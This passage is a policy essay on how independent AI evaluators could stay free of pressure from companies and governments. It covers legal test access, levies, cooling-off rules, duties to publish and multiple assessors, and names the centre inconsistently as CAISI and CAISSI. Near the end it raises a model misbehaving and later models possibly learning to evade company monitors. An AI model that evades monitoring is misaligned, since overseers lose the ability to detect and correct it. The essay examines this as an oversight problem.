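In April 2026 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, invited two White House officials to manage the centre with him, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. They were Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whose office later asked the companies to withhold models from AISI. By October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. An official said the move was necessary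 because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI staff to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. By then the centre had also stopped publishing its research. It was still publishing in July, when it and AISI released their assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, but in August members of Congress began asking why its reports had stopped. DualChem's results did come out in October, through Scale, the centre's commercial partner.

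Critics fear that officials will alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. The anonymous accounts do not show that this has happened, and the silence may have an innocent explanation, such as the lack of a permanent director. But readers cannot rule out interference without seeing the reports.

Defenders of the change argue that a small, obscure office could gain influence and money by moving closer to the president. ACDA gained influence this way under Kennedy but lost it under later presidents who disliked its advice. A testing centre has more to lose than a policy office from depending on the president's favour, because foreign governments and the public have to believe its measurements.

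In June the Commerce Department, CAISSI's parent, imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos model that forced the company to disable it for all users for two weeks. Whether or not CAISSI's tests played any part in that decision, companies might now hesitate to show the centre weaknesses that the department could use against them. By July the administration was also deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

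### A right of access, and somewhere to use it

A legal right to test models would end assessors' dependence on companies' goodwill. The EU's AI Office has this right, and Britain would need legislation to give it to AISI. A company that refused a test would also be clearly in breach of the law. Arthur Dean made the same argument about refusals in 1962, when he was arguing for compulsory inspections.

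Making testing a condition of selling a model in Britain would not have solved AISI's problem in September, because Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. If the British government had demanded the model anyway, Anthropic would have had to choose between two governments, and it would probably have obeyed the American one. Only an agreement with the US government could reliably prevent that, for example a promise that AISI could start testing within a fixed number of days after the American agencies did.

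A company forced to give access might also hand over as little as possible. The law would therefore have to specify that access includes a version of the model without safeguards, the model's written reasoning, enough time, and staff who can answer questions. OpenAI voluntarily gave METR the first two.

Government-owned computers would also help by keeping assessors' questions private. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol over the internet while the company ran the model. Under such an arrangement, a company could in principle record the questions and train its next model on them. Running the model on government machines would prevent this, but the company would have to hand over the model, which would be worth billions of dollars to a thief who copied it. AISI's accident in July probably reduced confidence in government security, although no model escaped.

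Testers of open-weight models already need only computers, but these are expensive. If each chip rented for $2 an hour, CAISI's whole annual allocation would rent about 570 chips for a year and leave nothing for salaries.

### Paying assessors and their staff

An assessor funded by the legislature does not depend on companies for money, but ministers can still cut its budget or keep it too small. A compulsory levy on AI developers could raise more, but a company must not be able to reduce its payment or choose another assessor after a bad result. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed an independent standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers and charges them fees. Such a body could pay well and hire quickly, but its members might dominate it, so it would need a board they did not control and a public agency able to overrule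 it. A levy paid directly to a government institute would avoid domination by members but leave the institute as exposed to politicians as it would be with legislative funding.

Higher pay would make it easier for specialists to stay. AISI has recruited good people for less than companies offer, so salary is evidently not all that attracts them. But no government is likely to match the value of shares in a fast-growing company. A tester who gives up such shares for a few years may reasonably want to join a company later to get them, and that prospect creates a conflict of interest.

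Cooling-off periods address that conflict by making people wait before they join a company they have assessed. A long wait could leave specialists badly out of date, because at the pace AISI measured on cyber tasks, AI capabilities would double three times in a year. Many would refuse to join an institute on those terms. It would make more sense to require a long wait only of the few officials who sign off on results, and a shorter one of everyone else. Staff who arrive from AI companies could sell their shares and stay out of tests of their former employer's models for a fixed time. A published rule would also have protected Burns, because the administration would have had to show that he broke it or admit that it was removing him for another reason.

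### A duty to publish, and more than one assessor

A duty to publish is the only remedy here that guards against pressure from both companies and politicians. A law could require CAISSI to release a summary of each evaluation by a deadline, stating which model it tested, what access the company gave, anything withheld and who asked to withhold it. Testers would have to leave out details that could help an attacker. An agency under pressure could still comply by publishing only generalities, and companies might share less if they expected the agency to publish everything. But officials could no longer stop the reports altogether without breaking the law or persuading Congress to change it.

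Executive Order 14409, by contrast, keeps its tests of cyber capabilities classified. Developers who take part may have to give the government a model up to 30 days before its first release to selected partners. The director of the National Security Agency helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process could catch a mistake. It proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MITRE or Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure buildings and cannot take much outside work. Officials would still make the final decision. The federation acknowledges that this would take extra time and money.

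The proposal would add a second group of assessors that does not depend on AI developers. The centres do depend on the Defense Department, however. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia are also federally funded research centres, and their history suggests that an assessor paid by an agency can share that agency's view of how much risk to accept. The centres would therefore be a good check on the calculations but a weaker check on the policy about acceptable risk.

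Non-profit groups could supply some of what the centres lack, since they can criticise a government in public. Having more assessors would also make it harder to cut off every source of information at once, as METR's work on Opus 5.5 showed. But a company free to choose its assessor could pick the one it expects to be most lenient, so a public body should assign them. Assessors should also use different tests where they can. If five institutes ran the same questions on the same software, combining their results would not remove a shared error, just as combining results did not remove one from estimates of Soviet yields.

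### Does distance cost competence?

The main argument against keeping assessors independent is that the companies have most of the expertise, so an assessor who stays away from them will misunderstand the models, use them badly and miss what they can do. METR's experience with OpenAI is good evidence for this. OpenAI gave METR the model's raw reasoning, reports of incidents inside the company and a guide to setting up its software, and METR would have known much less without them. Defenders of the weapons laboratories made a similar case for consulting people who had designed bombs.

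But most of the remedies don't restrict technical contact. Testers can talk to a company's engineers every day without needing its money or its approval to publish. METR already talks to companies' engineers without taking their money, and its early 2026 report shows that companies will sometimes give up the right to approve what testers publish. Cooling-off periods are the exception, since they would keep some experts away.

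People who know a model well can still miss its faults, as AISI's discoveries before release have shown. The university seismologists who corrected official estimates of the yields of Soviet nuclear tests worked from open earthquake records. Researchers can study open-weight models in much the same way, but they need someone to give them access to closed models.

The argument from expertise is most convincing for questions about what happens inside a company. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because OpenAI could then see the problem. If later models appeared to behave better, METR would have to ask whether they had improved or had learned to avoid the company's monitors. METR says nobody can settle this with the usual pre-release tests, because doing so requires deep access to a company's internal systems. An assessor with that much access would depend on the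 company more than any institute does now, unless the law had already settled who paid the assessor and who could stop it from publishing.
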